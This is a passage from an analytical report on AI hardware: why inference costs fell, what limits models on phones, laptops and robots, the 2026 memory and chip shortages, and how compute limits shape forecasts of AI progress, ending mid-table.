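Because of how ChatGPT was designed, a published score for GPT-5 at high effort described only some of what its users received. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in 2025, software in ChatGPT sent each message to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model, and users who reached their limit got a smaller version. Plus subscribers had a context of 32,000 tokens with the fast model, while developers who paid by the token could use up to 400,000.

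### How much of the fall is due to hardware?

Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips companies buy have provided about 49% more arithmetic per dollar each year since 2023. If hardware contributed nothing else, it would account for only about 16% of a 13-fold fall on a logarithmic scale, leaving a factor of about 8.7 (13 ÷ 1.49) for everything else.

That is probably too low for agents, because the 49% counts peak arithmetic but not memory or links. By the Inference Performance Index, a unit of compute could run about 1.77 times as many agents in mid-2026 as a year before. Multiplying the two gains gives about a 2.6-fold gain per dollar, or 38% of the fall on a logarithmic scale. This is a rough upper estimate, since it combines figures for different periods and applies a measure for agents to the cost of answering exam questions.

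The timing also suggests that better hardware explains little of the fall in cost. According to Epoch AI, arithmetic per dollar improved by only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024. Yet *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve* reports that the cost of reaching GPT-4's score on one coding benchmark fell about 400-fold, from about $0.60 per task in June 2023 to $0.0014 with Llama 3.3 70B, a much smaller model that Meta released in December 2024.

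The rest of the price drop reflects lower profit margins as well as technical progress, including smaller models that match older, larger ones, shorter reasoning and better serving software. Prices alone don't show how much each contributed. Zhu warns that in a market with subsidies, list prices may differ greatly from the cost of running a model. If providers are now selling below cost, part of the drop could reverse when they need to make a profit.

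## What limits AI on phones, laptops and robots?

A model that runs on the user's device works without an internet connection, keeps private data there and has no per-token fee. But the device's memory is small and slow, and a phone also has to run on a battery and stay cool enough to hold.

| Device | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Sustained power | Speed limit, 8-billion-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
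| Flagship phone, 2025 | 16 GB, shared with apps | about 58 GB/s | roughly 1.5 to 4 W | 15 tokens/s |
| Laptop with Nvidia RTX 4050, on battery | 6 GB on the graphics chip | 192 GB/s | 34 W for the graphics chip | 48 tokens/s |
| Apple laptop with M4 Max | up to 128 GB, shared with apps | 546 GB/s | below 140 W, its charger's limit | 137 tokens/s |
| Nvidia B200, data centre | 192 GB | 8,000 GB/s | 1,000 W | 2,000 tokens/s |

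The last column assumes 4-bit weights, which take 4 GB, and counts only the time to read them for one user. In *Is Your NPU Ready for LLMs?*, Cai, Tian and colleagues (2026) measured the phone's bandwidth at 57 to 60 GB per second on a Xiaomi 15. The phone's sustained power is an estimate from the heat tests below.

A phone's memory also holds the operating system and other apps, so a model can use perhaps half of it. That is enough for 8 billion weights on a 16 GB phone. On an iPhone 16 Pro, which has 8 GB, the same weights would leave no room for a KV cache.

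### One user, no batching

A data centre can read a model's weights once for dozens of users, but a phone reads them for only one, so memory bandwidth limits its speed. In tests by Cai and colleagues, the Xiaomi 15 ran a 4-bit version of Llama 3.2 3B at up to 27 tokens per second. The phone's measured bandwidth would allow about 32 tokens per second, given that the model takes up about 1.8 GB, including the scaling factors that 4-bit formats store.

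Phones move data about as efficiently as data-centre chips. The chip in a 2025 phone draws about 6 W when it runs a model at full speed and moves roughly 9 GB per second for each watt, compared with 8 for the B200, a data-centre chip. The data centre's advantage is that each byte it moves serves many users.

Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligence per Watt*, measured how much energy processing queries in batches saves. They ran an 8-billion-weight model on a B200 and raised the batch size from 1 to 64. The chip's power rose from 255 to 883 W, but the energy per query fell from 6,449 to 548 joules.

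Devices have some spare capacity for arithmetic. Each time the Xiaomi 15's graphics processor reads a model's 4-bit weights from memory, it could process about 18 tokens before arithmetic became the limit. Speculative decoding could use that spare capacity, as could an app that generates several answers at once and picks the best.

Mixture-of-experts models also suit a single user, if they fit in memory. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b uses about 5 billion of its 117 billion weights for each token. A laptop with one user gets the full saving from this, while a busy server loses much of it. An M4 Max with enough memory could in principle generate about 200 tokens per second with this model, compared with about 9 for a model of the same size that used every weight. But the weights take up about 60 GB, so no phone can hold them in memory.

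### Tokens per charge

The energy used per token is the power divided by the output speed. A model with 3 billion weights takes up 1.5 GB at 4 bits per weight. A phone with a memory bandwidth of 75 GB per second could generate 50 tokens per second with this model, using 0.1 joules per token at 5 W. A 15 Wh battery holds 54,000 joules, enough for 540,000 tokens over three hours.

The table compares this calculation with measurements that Cai and colleagues made on a OnePlus 15, a 2025 phone. They ran Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 7B on the phone's ordinary processor.

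| | 3 billion weights, assumed | 3 billion, measured | 8 billion weights, assumed | 7 billion, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 50 | 30.5 | 19 | 14.3 |
| Joules per token | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| Tokens from 15 Wh | 540,000 | 257,000 | 202,000 | 123,000 |
| Hours of writing | 3 | 2.3 | 3 | 2.4 |

The measured figures are still optimistic because they cover only the phone's main chip, with the screen off and flight mode on, and the phone started each test cool. Some 2025 phones, though, have batteries well above 15 Wh.

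Energy measurements are higher when they cover the whole phone. For *MELTing point* (2024), Laskaridis, Katevas and colleagues removed the batteries from several phones and connected the phones to a power monitor. A Galaxy S23 and an iPhone 14 Pro used 0.58 to 0.76 joules per token with a 3-billion-weight model, which would allow about 490 to 590 short answers per charge. These figures include the energy used by the rest of the phone and later ones do not, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement since then is real.

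In *LLM Inference at the Edge*, Tummalapalli, Pal and colleagues (2026) tested a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B. An iPhone 16 Pro used 5% of its battery to write about 16,400 tokens, which works out at about 0.15 joules per token. The team reports a similar 0.146 joules for a Galaxy S24 Ultra, but that excludes the 91 seconds the phone spent processing a 258-token prompt before each answer. Including that time raises the figure to about 0.37 joules.

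These numbers are good enough for conversation. At 300 tokens per answer, the 7-billion-weight model could give about 400 answers on a 15 Wh charge. Agents can need far more output for a single task. The median call in SemiAnalysis's coding-agent recordings produced 444 output tokens, so a task with 100 calls of that length would need about 44,000. Generating them with the 7-billion-weight model on the OnePlus 15 would take 52 minutes and use 36% of a 15 Wh battery, even if long contexts took no extra time or energy.

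The phone could not run the task. Llama 3.1 8B stores about 131 KB of keys and values per token, so the median input in those recordings, 142,000 tokens, would need 18.6 GB, which is more than the phone's total memory. An agent on a phone needs either much shorter contexts or a model designed to store far less per token.

### Heat

Heat limits AI on phones, which have no fans. In *EnerInfer*, Zou, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that the outer shell of a phone running a model at full speed can pass 42°C within 100 seconds and 45°C within 200. They treat 42°C as the limit for comfort. Laskaridis and colleagues had measured 47.9°C on an iPhone 14 Pro.

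Phones slow down to avoid overheating, which engineers call throttling. To measure this slowdown, Tummalapalli and colleagues ran the same prompt for a long essay 20 times on each of four devices, with one-second pauses between runs. All ran Qwen 2.5 1.5B with 4-bit weights in a room at about 22°C.

| Device | Fastest run (tokens/s) | Speed after warming up (tokens/s) |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone 16 Pro | 40.5 | 23.7 |
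| Galaxy S24 Ultra | 12.2 | 10.4 |
| Laptop with RTX 4050, on battery | 138.9 | 131.7 |
| Raspberry Pi 5 with Hailo-10H chip | 6.9 | 6.9 |

The iPhone lost about 40% of its speed, most of it within the first few essays. The Samsung phone slowed less, but only because the researchers kept it cool by leaving the screen off and feeding in the prompt in small pieces, which partly explains the 91-second wait. In earlier runs without those settings, the phone cut its graphics processor to its lowest frequency. The two phones also ran different software, so the table doesn't show which has the better chip.

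A benchmark that times one answer on a phone that is still cool would overstate the iPhone's sustained speed by about 70%. Tummalapalli and colleagues point out that MLPerf Inference, which now includes language models on small devices, measures peak performance and does not track throttling.

The laptop had a fan and held its speed, but its battery drained quickly. The 20 essays took under six minutes and used 12% of the charge. At that rate the battery would last about 46 minutes, much less than the paper's estimate of two to three hours.

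Running a chip more slowly can save a lot of energy. A slower chip can run at a lower voltage, and the energy for each operation grows roughly with the square of the voltage, so cutting the voltage by 15% cuts that energy by about 28%. Zou and colleagues found that giving up 20% of the speed produced 40% more tokens per joule, counting only the AI processor and the memory. The whole device saved less, at most 11% in their tests, because the screen and other parts also draw power.

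*Sustainability Is Not Linear* (2026) warns that slowing a phone down (throttling) can raise the total energy it uses over a long session. The phone takes longer to finish, so its other parts stay on for longer. The paper suggests switching a hot phone to a smaller model instead. This would keep the phone usable, but the quality of its answers would depend on its temperature.

The lost speed hardly matters for ordinary chat. Zou and colleagues cite a finding that people read about 4.8 tokens per second and listen to about 3.3, so 10 per second is plenty. Speed matters more with a reasoning model, because the user has to wait for it to finish working that users mostly don't read. If the working runs to 2,000 tokens, the wait is more than three minutes at 10 tokens per second and just over a minute at 30. But a few such questions in a row at 30 tokens per second would overheat the phone.

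### What the AI processor adds

Most new phones have a neural processing unit (NPU), a part of the main chip designed for AI arithmetic. Manufacturers advertise its speed in trillions of operations per second. That speed helps mainly with prefill, the processing of input, where arithmetic is the limit. On the OnePlus 15, the NPU processed input for Llama 3.2 3B at 815 tokens per second, compared with 110 on the ordinary processor. The NPU generated output at no more than 19 tokens per second, compared with 30.5 on the ordinary processor.

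Cai and colleagues attribute the difference to memory. The NPU they examined reads from main memory at only about 40 GB per second on its direct path, and its cache is a twelfth the size of the CPU cores' cache. The usual software also reserves space for a long context in advance and does unnecessary calculations on it.

Cai and colleagues found that the NPU often used two to four times as much energy per generated token as the other processors, but Zou and colleagues describe NPUs as much more efficient than graphics processors. Software probably explains much of the disagreement. In Cai and colleagues' tests, the CPU sometimes used up to 30% of the energy checking whether the NPU had finished. They estimate that better settings could cut energy use with the NPU by up to 53%.

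Faster NPU settings can also make the model worse. Storing intermediate results as 16-bit integers more than doubled the speed and more than halved the energy per token for two Llama models, but it raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 5% to 21%. With another program, two models produced useless output on the NPU, with perplexities above 1,000, although the same files worked on the phone's other processors. The cause was a software error that read the wrong part of memory, which published scores for the models would not show.

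### How far behind the frontier?

In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best open models that fit on one top gaming GPU matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. It concluded that a company would struggle to keep a market advantage by offering a fixed level of ability, because people would soon be able to run an equally capable model themselves.

Epoch AI's estimate is for Nvidia's RTX 5090, a desktop card that then cost nearly $2,500 and has 32 GB of memory and about 30 times a phone's bandwidth. Few people own one, so Epoch AI's description of models that run on a personal computer as accessible to billions of people is an exaggeration for models that need this card. Phones must be further behind, but the estimate does not cover them.

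According to Epoch AI, the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its capabilities index since January 2026. This newer figure does not update the earlier one, because it counts open models of any size, and the largest need hundreds of gigabytes of memory. Kimi K2.6, for example, takes up 500 GB at 4 bits per weight, nearly four times the memory of the best-equipped M4 Max laptop.

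Saad-Falcon and colleagues measured what share of people's requests a local model can handle. They used about a million single-turn questions and defined a local model as one that uses at most 20 billion weights per token. The best local model answered 23% successfully in 2023, 49% in 2024 and 71% in 2025.

The headline figure of 88.7% is less useful. It counts a question as answered if any of more than 20 local models got it right, but users don't know in advance which model that will be. Lucky guesses also inflate it. On questions with ten possible answers, 20 models guessing at random would produce at least one right answer 88% of the time. On SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, the best single model scored 51.5%, while at least one model was right on 83.6% of questions.

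The 71% figure also applies only to gpt-oss-120b on an M4 Max with 128 GB of memory. On an iPhone 16 Pro, a 4-billion-weight model got 38% of a test set right and took 37 seconds per question. The same model at the same precision got 44.5% on the M4 Max. Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy on the phone to its compressed format and its shortage of memory for the cache.

### What equal scores can hide

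The gap between local and closed models depends heavily on the task. In ordinary chat, the best local model did about as well as the best closed one, though an AI judge only checked whether answers were at least as good as those of Qwen3-235B, an open model. The gap was about 7 points on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, and 10 to 16 points on SuperGPQA, depending on which of the paper's tables is used. The reported gap on a set of reasoning questions is 5.6 points, but the paper's scores of 82.9% and 67.3% differ by 15.6.

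A small model has less room for facts. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li estimated in 2024 that a language model can store about 2 bits of knowledge per weight. By that estimate, a model with 3 billion weights can hold about 0.75 GB of facts, and one with a trillion weights about 250 GB. Training can make a small model do well on popular benchmarks, but it can't make room for all the other facts a large model can hold. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular benchmarks, so the real lag behind leading models may be longer than 6 to 12 months.

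A phone can look up missing facts online, but it then needs a connection and has to process the pages it finds. Missing agent skills are harder to make up for, because errors add up over many steps and long contexts need more memory than the device has.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues also tried two sets of agent tasks, 245 in all. MiniMax-M2.5, a large open model, solved 37.5% of one set on the M4 Max and 39.7% on eight H100s. On the other set it solved 14.2% and 16.4%, respectively. Compressing the model to fit the smaller machine therefore seems to have reduced accuracy only slightly, though with so few tasks the differences could be chance. The M4 Max took about 11 times as long and used two to three times as much energy, between 7 and 16 kilojoules per task. The higher figure is about 4% of a large laptop's battery. However, the reported times of 22 and 52 seconds seem very short for such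 tasks, so they may describe single calls to the model.

### Robots and vehicles

A robot also has only one user, and it has to act without delay. Many recent robots use a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction into movements. Chen cites these models as a main reason to study decode for a single user, though he measured data-centre chips rather than robots.

The L4, one of the chips Chen covers, is a reasonable stand-in for a robot's computer. Its memory bandwidth is 300 GB per second, compared with 273 GB per second for Nvidia's Jetson AGX Thor, a robot computer that draws up to 130 W. OpenVLA, an open model from 2024 with 7 billion weights, generates seven tokens for each movement of a robot arm. The table uses Chen's times for a language model of about that size and leaves out the time to process the camera image.

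| Set-up on the L4 | Time per token | Time per movement | Distance a car covers at 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weights | 62.3 ms | 436 ms | 12 m |
| 4-bit weights, software suited to the chip | 17.4 ms | 122 ms | 3.4 m |

Smaller computers are slower still. The Raspberry Pi with a Hailo chip ran at only 6.9 tokens per second, even with a much smaller model. It never throttled, though, which matters for a machine that has to run all day. Tummalapalli and colleagues give its power as 1.87 W for the whole system, but they also list its idle power as about 3.5 W, so the sensor must have missed part of the system.

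Designers avoid the problem by not using a large model to control every movement. In Helix, a system the robot company Figure described in 2025, a model with 7 billion weights interprets the scene seven to nine times a second, and a smaller one with 80 million weights adjusts the robot's movements 200 times a second. Designers can also have the robot plan a series of movements at once, but it may then react late to unexpected events.

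For safety, the slowest response matters more than the average. A car that usually brakes within 100 milliseconds but occasionally takes two seconds is dangerous, and an average output speed would not reveal the delays. This is also the main argument against relying on the cloud, since a mobile network may usually return an answer quickly but return none in a tunnel. Braking and balance control therefore have to run on board, while a data centre can help with tasks that can wait, such as interpreting a complicated request.

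Heat and power are easier to manage in a vehicle than in a phone. In tests by Laskaridis and colleagues, an earlier Jetson computer running at 50 W with its fan at full speed barely slowed over 50 prompts, while an iPhone 14 Pro slowed from the start. An electric car that needs 15 kW to drive would lose about 3% of its range to a 500 W computer.

### Dividing the work with the cloud

Phones already divide AI work between the device and the cloud. In the system Apple described in 2025, a model with about 3 billion weights, stored at 2 bits each, runs on the phone, and harder requests go to Apple's servers. The phone sends and receives only text, which takes little data.

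Sending work to a server can also save the phone's battery. In a test by Zou and colleagues, a phone drew about 38% more power when it polished a piece of text itself than when a server did it. Someone with a nearly empty battery may therefore prefer to use a server even for a task the phone can manage.

It is less clear whether local models save energy overall. Saad-Falcon and colleagues propose a measure called intelligence per watt, which is accuracy divided by power. They report that the iPhone scores about 7 times as high as the M4 Max with the same model, though their accuracy and power figures imply about 22 times. But the measure doesn't account for time, and the iPhone took ten times as long. The iPhone still used less energy per question, about 350 joules compared with about 840 for the M4 Max. Even that comparison is doubtful, because they report 240 W for the M4 Max, but the lowest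 power rating in their list of chips is 145 W and appears to be for the same machine.

In a simulated day with 80 million questions, sending each question to the smallest model that could answer it used 80% less energy than sending everything to the large model. The small models ran on M4 Max machines and the large one ran in a data centre. With a router that chose correctly 80% of the time, the saving was 64%.

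Saad-Falcon and colleagues acknowledge that most of the saving comes from smaller models, not local hardware. A provider could run the same small models in a data centre, process many users' questions together and probably save even more. The simulation also assumes that every routing mistake sends a question to the large model. A real router would sometimes leave a hard question with a small model, and the user would get a wrong answer. The stronger reasons to run a model locally are privacy, working offline and relieving data centres that are short of chips.

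### What the memory shortage has done

Devices need more memory to run better models, but memory became much more expensive in 2026 because of demand from AI data centres. Killian (2026) reports in *Budget smartphone market collapses under the weight of memory shortages* that memory now makes up as much as 64% of the cost of cheaper phones. If the price of memory rises in proportion to its capacity, 50% more memory would raise the total cost of such a phone by up to 32%.

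Memory costs have affected cheap phones most. TechSpot's *Budget smartphones are the next victim of the memory crisis* (2026) reports that the research firm Omdia attributes a 22% yearly decline in cheaper phones to these costs. In July, Wang's *Memory price surge may soften 2026 smartphone shipment declines* (2026) reported that brands were offering fewer cheap and mid-range models, but that the industry thought total phone shipments might fall by less than 10%.

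In November, Wang (2026) reported a fall of nearly 20% in 2026 shipments of the main chips in phones, along with weaker sales of phones and notebooks, in *Memory price surge hits smartphones, cutting 2026 mobile SoC shipments nearly 20%*. Wang says memory prices are likely to keep rising through 2027. The drop in phone sales may be smaller than 20%, because chip shipments can fall faster than phone sales if manufacturers use up their stocks.

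Laptop makers face the same costs. *AI memory crunch hits smartphones and PCs, splitting winners from losers* (Li, 2026) describes a widening gap between premium brands and those that depend on cheaper devices. The best local models will therefore probably keep improving for people with expensive machines, while many others see little change.

In December 2025 the research firm TrendForce expected cheap phones to drop back to 4 GB of memory in 2026. An 8-billion-weight model at 4 bits per weight would fill that, and a 3-billion-weight model would leave little room for the operating system and other apps. Owners of such phones will have to use the cloud for nearly all AI tasks.

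## Is the supply of AI hardware keeping up with demand?

The companies that make memory for phones also make it for AI data centres, and in 2026 they could not make enough for both. In November Epoch AI reported that demand for AI chips was still outstripping supply. The size of the gap is much harder to establish, mainly because nobody has a good measure of demand.

### The parts that ran short

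The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the logic dies that do an AI chip's arithmetic, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make its high-bandwidth memory (HBM). TSMC then places the dies and memory stacks side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. This step is called advanced packaging, and it is needed because ordinary packaging cannot fit enough connections between them. A shortage of dies, memory or packaging delays the whole chip.

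Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used more than 90% of the world's advanced packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) supply, but only about 12% of its advanced logic. It calculated these shares from estimates of each company's chip sales, allowing for the time between making a component and shipping the chip (about 16 weeks for logic and 8 for packaging). Epoch AI concludes that packaging and memory limited production. A chip designer that needs more logic can outbid a phone maker for it, but when AI companies already buy nearly all of a component, they can get more only if someone builds new capacity.

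AI companies' high share of HBM and advanced packaging doesn't prove a shortage, though, because these components go almost entirely into AI chips and AI companies would buy most of them even in a glut. Better evidence is that by May 2026 all three HBM makers had effectively sold out and customers had reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix (Epoch AI, *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*, 2026).

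Packaging was the tightest limit on supply in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC then nearly doubled its packaging capacity in a year, to roughly 70,000 wafers a month, and the four designers' share fell to between 80% and 85%. Memory became the new bottleneck, and Epoch AI expected it to remain so through 2027.

Memory is also by far the most expensive part of the chip. Epoch AI estimates that it rose from 52% of the four designers' component costs in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025. Uncertainty about memory prices alone moves each figure by about four points, too little to explain the rise. Newer chips carry more memory, with 288 GB in Nvidia's B300 compared with 141 GB in its H200. The designers' total spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and memory accounted for about two-thirds of the increase.

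High-bandwidth memory (HBM) takes three to four times as many silicon wafers per gigabyte as ordinary memory, according to *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. If a manufacturer that makes only ordinary memory switches 20% of its wafers to HBM, it makes 20% less ordinary memory, and its total output in gigabytes falls by about 13% to 15%. Demand from data centres can therefore cause a shortage of memory for phones even while factories run at full capacity. Some memory prices rose by more than 600% in 2025.

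Advanced logic chips became scarcer in 2026. Nvidia's Vera Rubin and Google's newest TPUs need TSMC's 3-nanometre process. The production lines for that process ran at about 70% of capacity in early 2025, but close to or above 100% from late 2025, partly because TSMC delayed maintenance. Nvidia and Broadcom reportedly asked TSMC for more capacity and did not get it.

### New factories and the risk of a glut

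A new chip factory usually takes two to four years to build, so output in 2026 depends on what manufacturers invested several years earlier. CNAS found that TSMC and the main memory makers invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, although the AI boom had already begun. Memory makers were losing money at the time. Progress in memory density had also stalled over the past decade, so they couldn't rely on fitting more memory onto each wafer.

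Chip manufacturers had reason to be cautious about expanding. The memory industry had more than 20 significant producers in the 1990s and now has three main ones, because companies repeatedly built factories during booms and went bankrupt in the busts that followed. Orders are also an unreliable guide to demand. During the shortage that followed the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, customers placed duplicate orders to be sure of getting enough chips, and manufacturers that expanded to fill them ended up with idle capacity.

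Predictions of when the current shortage will end differ by years. *The United States' Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that Intel's chief executive expects no relief until 2028. SK Hynix's chief executive has said the shortage could last until 2030, but his company benefits if customers believe this and sign long contracts at high prices. Micron's new factories in Idaho will open in 2027 at the earliest.

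Others worry that supply will exceed demand. In July, *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand* (Wang, 2026) reported that a rally in memory-chip shares had stalled because investors feared oversupply. In September, another CSIS analysis, *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026), named future overcapacity as a risk alongside the present shortages across several industries.

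A glut could still follow a long shortage, because factories that companies started building in 2026 will open between about 2028 and 2030, whether or not demand has kept growing. A glut would hurt memory makers but make AI cheaper to run. Fear of a glut makes these companies build more slowly, which prolongs the shortage.

### How fast supply is growing

Epoch AI publishes several growth rates for the supply of AI hardware, and they are easy to confuse:

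| What Epoch AI measured | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Total memory bandwidth of chips shipped since 2022 | To the end of 2025 | 4.1-fold |
| Compute of the chips sold each quarter | Since 2022 | 3.3-fold |
| Compute of the chips sold each quarter | Since 2024 | 2.5-fold |
| Total compute of all chips sold to date | Year to mid-2026 | 2.6-fold |

The total memory bandwidth of the world's AI chips reached about 70 million terabytes per second by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). An H100 moves 3.35 terabytes per second, so this equals the bandwidth of about 21 million H100s. The chips' total arithmetic speed equaled that of just over 15 million H100s at around the same time. The bandwidth figure is higher partly because chips like the H200 have the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but faster memory.

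Total compute and quarterly sales can grow at different rates because a total includes everything sold in the past and reacts slowly when sales speed up or slow down. In this invented example, sales surge in the second year and then settle at 2.5-fold growth:

| Year | Sold during the year | Growth in sales | Total sold to date | Growth in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | | 1 | |
| 2 | 6 | 6-fold | 7 | 7-fold |
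| 3 | 15 | 2.5-fold | 22 | 3.1-fold |
| 4 | 37.5 | 2.5-fold | 59.5 | 2.7-fold |
| 5 | 93.8 | 2.5-fold | 153.3 | 2.6-fold |

For years after the surge, the total keeps growing faster than sales, but the two rates gradually converge. The real figures are similar. Epoch AI found that compute sold each quarter grew about 6-fold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and about 2.5-fold a year from 2024.

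The 3.3-fold figure is higher than the 2.5-fold figure because it includes the surge of 2023. Both describe sales. Epoch AI presents the 3.3-fold figure as growth in total computing capacity, but it fitted the trend to quarterly sales. That figure is also the fairer comparison for the 4.1-fold growth in bandwidth, because the two cover the same years. Comparing 4.1 with 2.5 would greatly exaggerate how much faster bandwidth is growing than arithmetic.

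The recent slowdown may be partly temporary, since Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of Rubin chips by the end of July 2026.

### Can the chips meet the demand?

By the end of 2025 Nvidia had sold roughly 48,000 racks' worth of GB200 and GB300 chips. Using its May 2026 model, Epoch AI estimated that if all these chips ran Kimi K2.6, they could together produce between 500 million and 20 billion output tokens per second, depending on input length.

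Epoch AI used rough proxies for demand. The technology newsletter Exponential View estimated that all providers processed 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, or about 5 billion per second. Google said it processed 1.2 billion per second. Both figures had grown about 10-fold in a year, while Epoch AI expected capacity to grow 3.4-fold. Epoch AI concluded that a "compute crunch" was likely near, especially for agents with long contexts.

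If demand keeps growing that much faster than supply, demand will eventually overtake supply, but the date depends on whether the 5 billion tokens include input tokens. Epoch AI assumes that Google's figure does include them and divides it by nine to estimate output. It does not adjust Exponential View's figure, which probably also includes input. The last column below applies the same correction to that figure.

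| Input tokens per 1,000 output tokens | Capacity, output tokens per second | Exponential View's total, output tokens only |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 560 million |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 190 million |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 40 million |

If all 5 billion tokens were output, demand would overtake the 6 billion in the middle row within about two months. With the correction, capacity is 13 to 36 times demand, and demand would take 2.4 to 3.3 years to catch up at the same growth rates. The token counts are therefore weak evidence that a shortage is near.

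Epoch AI also estimated that the world's software engineers who use AI daily, about 14 million people, would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens per second if they all used it as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple. The lower figure is based on actual use at Meta. The higher one assumes engineers spend the full $300 a day that Apple reportedly allows some of its own, who may use far less.

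Epoch AI says the chips would struggle to meet this demand with 128,000-token inputs, but its demand estimate assumes 25,000 input tokens per 1,000 of output. With longer inputs, the same token use or budget yields less output, roughly 30 million to 1.1 billion tokens per second. The chips could produce 500 million, so they would fall short only if demand were in the upper part of that range.

Several other simplifications matter, and they pull in different directions:

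- The estimate covers only about 40% of the world's AI chips, measured by arithmetic speed. Counting the rest would raise capacity by up to 2.5 times, and probably by less, because older chips are worse at serving large models.
- It assumes that every chip serves users, but laboratories also need chips for training and research.
- Many popular models may be larger than Kimi K2.6. OpenAI charged 7.5 times as much per output token for GPT-5.5, and Epoch AI guesses that half of OpenAI's price was profit. If so, each GPT-5.5 token cost nearly four times as much to produce, and the same chips could produce only about a quarter as many.
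- Demand varies over the day, so a provider can run out of capacity in the afternoon and have idle chips at night.

More efficient models also make the growth rates harder to interpret. A smaller model that does the same job needs less hardware per token, so serving 10 times as many tokens may take far less than 10 times the capacity. But cheaper tokens make new uses worthwhile, which adds demand.

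### Prices and rationing

Prices and usage limits are better evidence of a shortage than token counts, because they show what happens when customers try to buy. The rental price of an old chip normally falls as better ones arrive, but CNAS reported in May 2026 that an H100 cost more to rent than it had several years earlier. Anthropic had tightened limits on Claude use at peak hours, and Google's chief executive said his company was short of capacity even as it expanded. So some customers already faced a shortage in the spring, even though the token counts suggest ample capacity.

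Later evidence also suggests a shortage, but less directly. Zhu's quality-adjusted index of token prices fell clearly in 2025 but did not fall between January and July 2026. A shortage would explain that, but so would companies deciding to take higher profits.

Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026. Its compute spending was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, both faster than the 2.5-fold growth in the compute of chips sold. Unless compute has become much more expensive, these two companies are taking a growing share of the supply.

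*There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem* (Hively, November 2026) reported that GPU prices had risen sharply as memory became scarcer. *Between a Rock and a Hard Place* (Williams, November 2026) described a continuing memory shortage that had led American companies to consider buying Chinese memory chips.

Restricted access to a company's best model is harder to interpret, because the company may lack the chips to serve it widely or may consider it dangerous.

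During a shortage, memory makers serve large cloud companies first because these companies have multi-year contracts and can pay high prices. Small companies and universities pay more or go without. CNAS compares the $30 million that Congress approved for a national AI research computing programme in fiscal year 2026 with roughly $690 billion of planned investment by the largest cloud companies.

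AI companies have to ration the chips they get. They can limit use, raise prices, serve a worse model, or take chips away from research. Epoch AI expects that in a shortage, companies would reserve the largest models for work that justifies a high price, such as programming, and most people would use smaller ones. Benchmark scores could then keep rising while the models most people use fell further behind the best. Epoch AI does not expect these models to get worse, though, because small models are improving quickly.

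### Chips or electricity?

According to CNAS, a lack of electricity for data centres was the most common obstacle for companies that wanted to expand in 2024 and 2025. In late 2025 Microsoft still named energy as its main concern, but in early 2026 OpenAI executives said their main constraint had shifted from power to chips. TSMC's chief executive likewise blamed the supply of wafers rather than power.

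At the end of 2026, memory is probably the tightest limit on the total supply of AI computing. TSMC's most advanced logic chips probably come next, followed by electricity and then packaging, which had begun to ease. Much of the evidence for this order dates from the first half of the year, so electricity's rank is especially uncertain. The order also differs between companies. For example, a company that has chips but no powered building to put them in is short of electricity.

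Electricity could easily become the main limit again. AI data centres already have a capacity of tens of gigawatts, comparable to the peak demand of New York State. Epoch AI finds that leading chips become about 40% more energy-efficient each year, so if the compute sold each quarter keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, the power new chips need will grow about 1.8-fold a year. More memory factories would let companies build chips faster, but some of those chips might then have to wait for a grid connection.

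The limits also affect each other. A company that expects a power shortage orders fewer chips, so chipmakers build fewer factories. Chips may then be scarce when the power becomes available.

Money may run short before chips or electricity do. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that five of the largest buyers, Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, were on track to spend more on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026 than their operations brought in. They can borrow to keep spending, but if lenders or shareholders stop supporting this, the shortage could end because demand fell, just as the new memory factories open.

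## How do hardware limits change forecasts of AI progress?

Many forecasts of AI progress start from how much computing power developers will have, so a shortage of chips, memory or electricity pushes back the forecast dates. The length of the delay depends on which quantity the forecaster projects and on whether algorithms would keep improving if computing power grew more slowly.

### From chips to dates

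Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* is a typical example. It estimates how much training compute "transformative AI" would need, meaning AI that would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. It then projects investment, the cost and supply of compute, and progress in algorithms. Forecasts of this kind have roughly four steps:

1. Project how much compute developers will have each year.
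2. Multiply by algorithmic progress. If a new method needs a third of the computation for the same result, the same chips provide three times as much "effective compute".
3. Convert effective compute into a capability, using the past relationship between the two.
4. Read off the year in which the capability passes some threshold.

Suppose an ability needs 1,000 times as much effective compute as developers have today. If compute grows 4-fold a year and algorithms improve 3-fold, effective compute grows 12-fold a year and the ability arrives in 2.8 years. If compute growth falls to 2-fold, the ability arrives in 3.9 years. If the slowdown also cuts algorithmic improvement to about 1.7-fold a year, half the original pace on a logarithmic scale, the ability arrives in 5.6 years.

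Hardware affects more than the size of the training run:

| Quantity in the forecast | Main hardware limits | What slows if the limit tightens |
|---|---|---|
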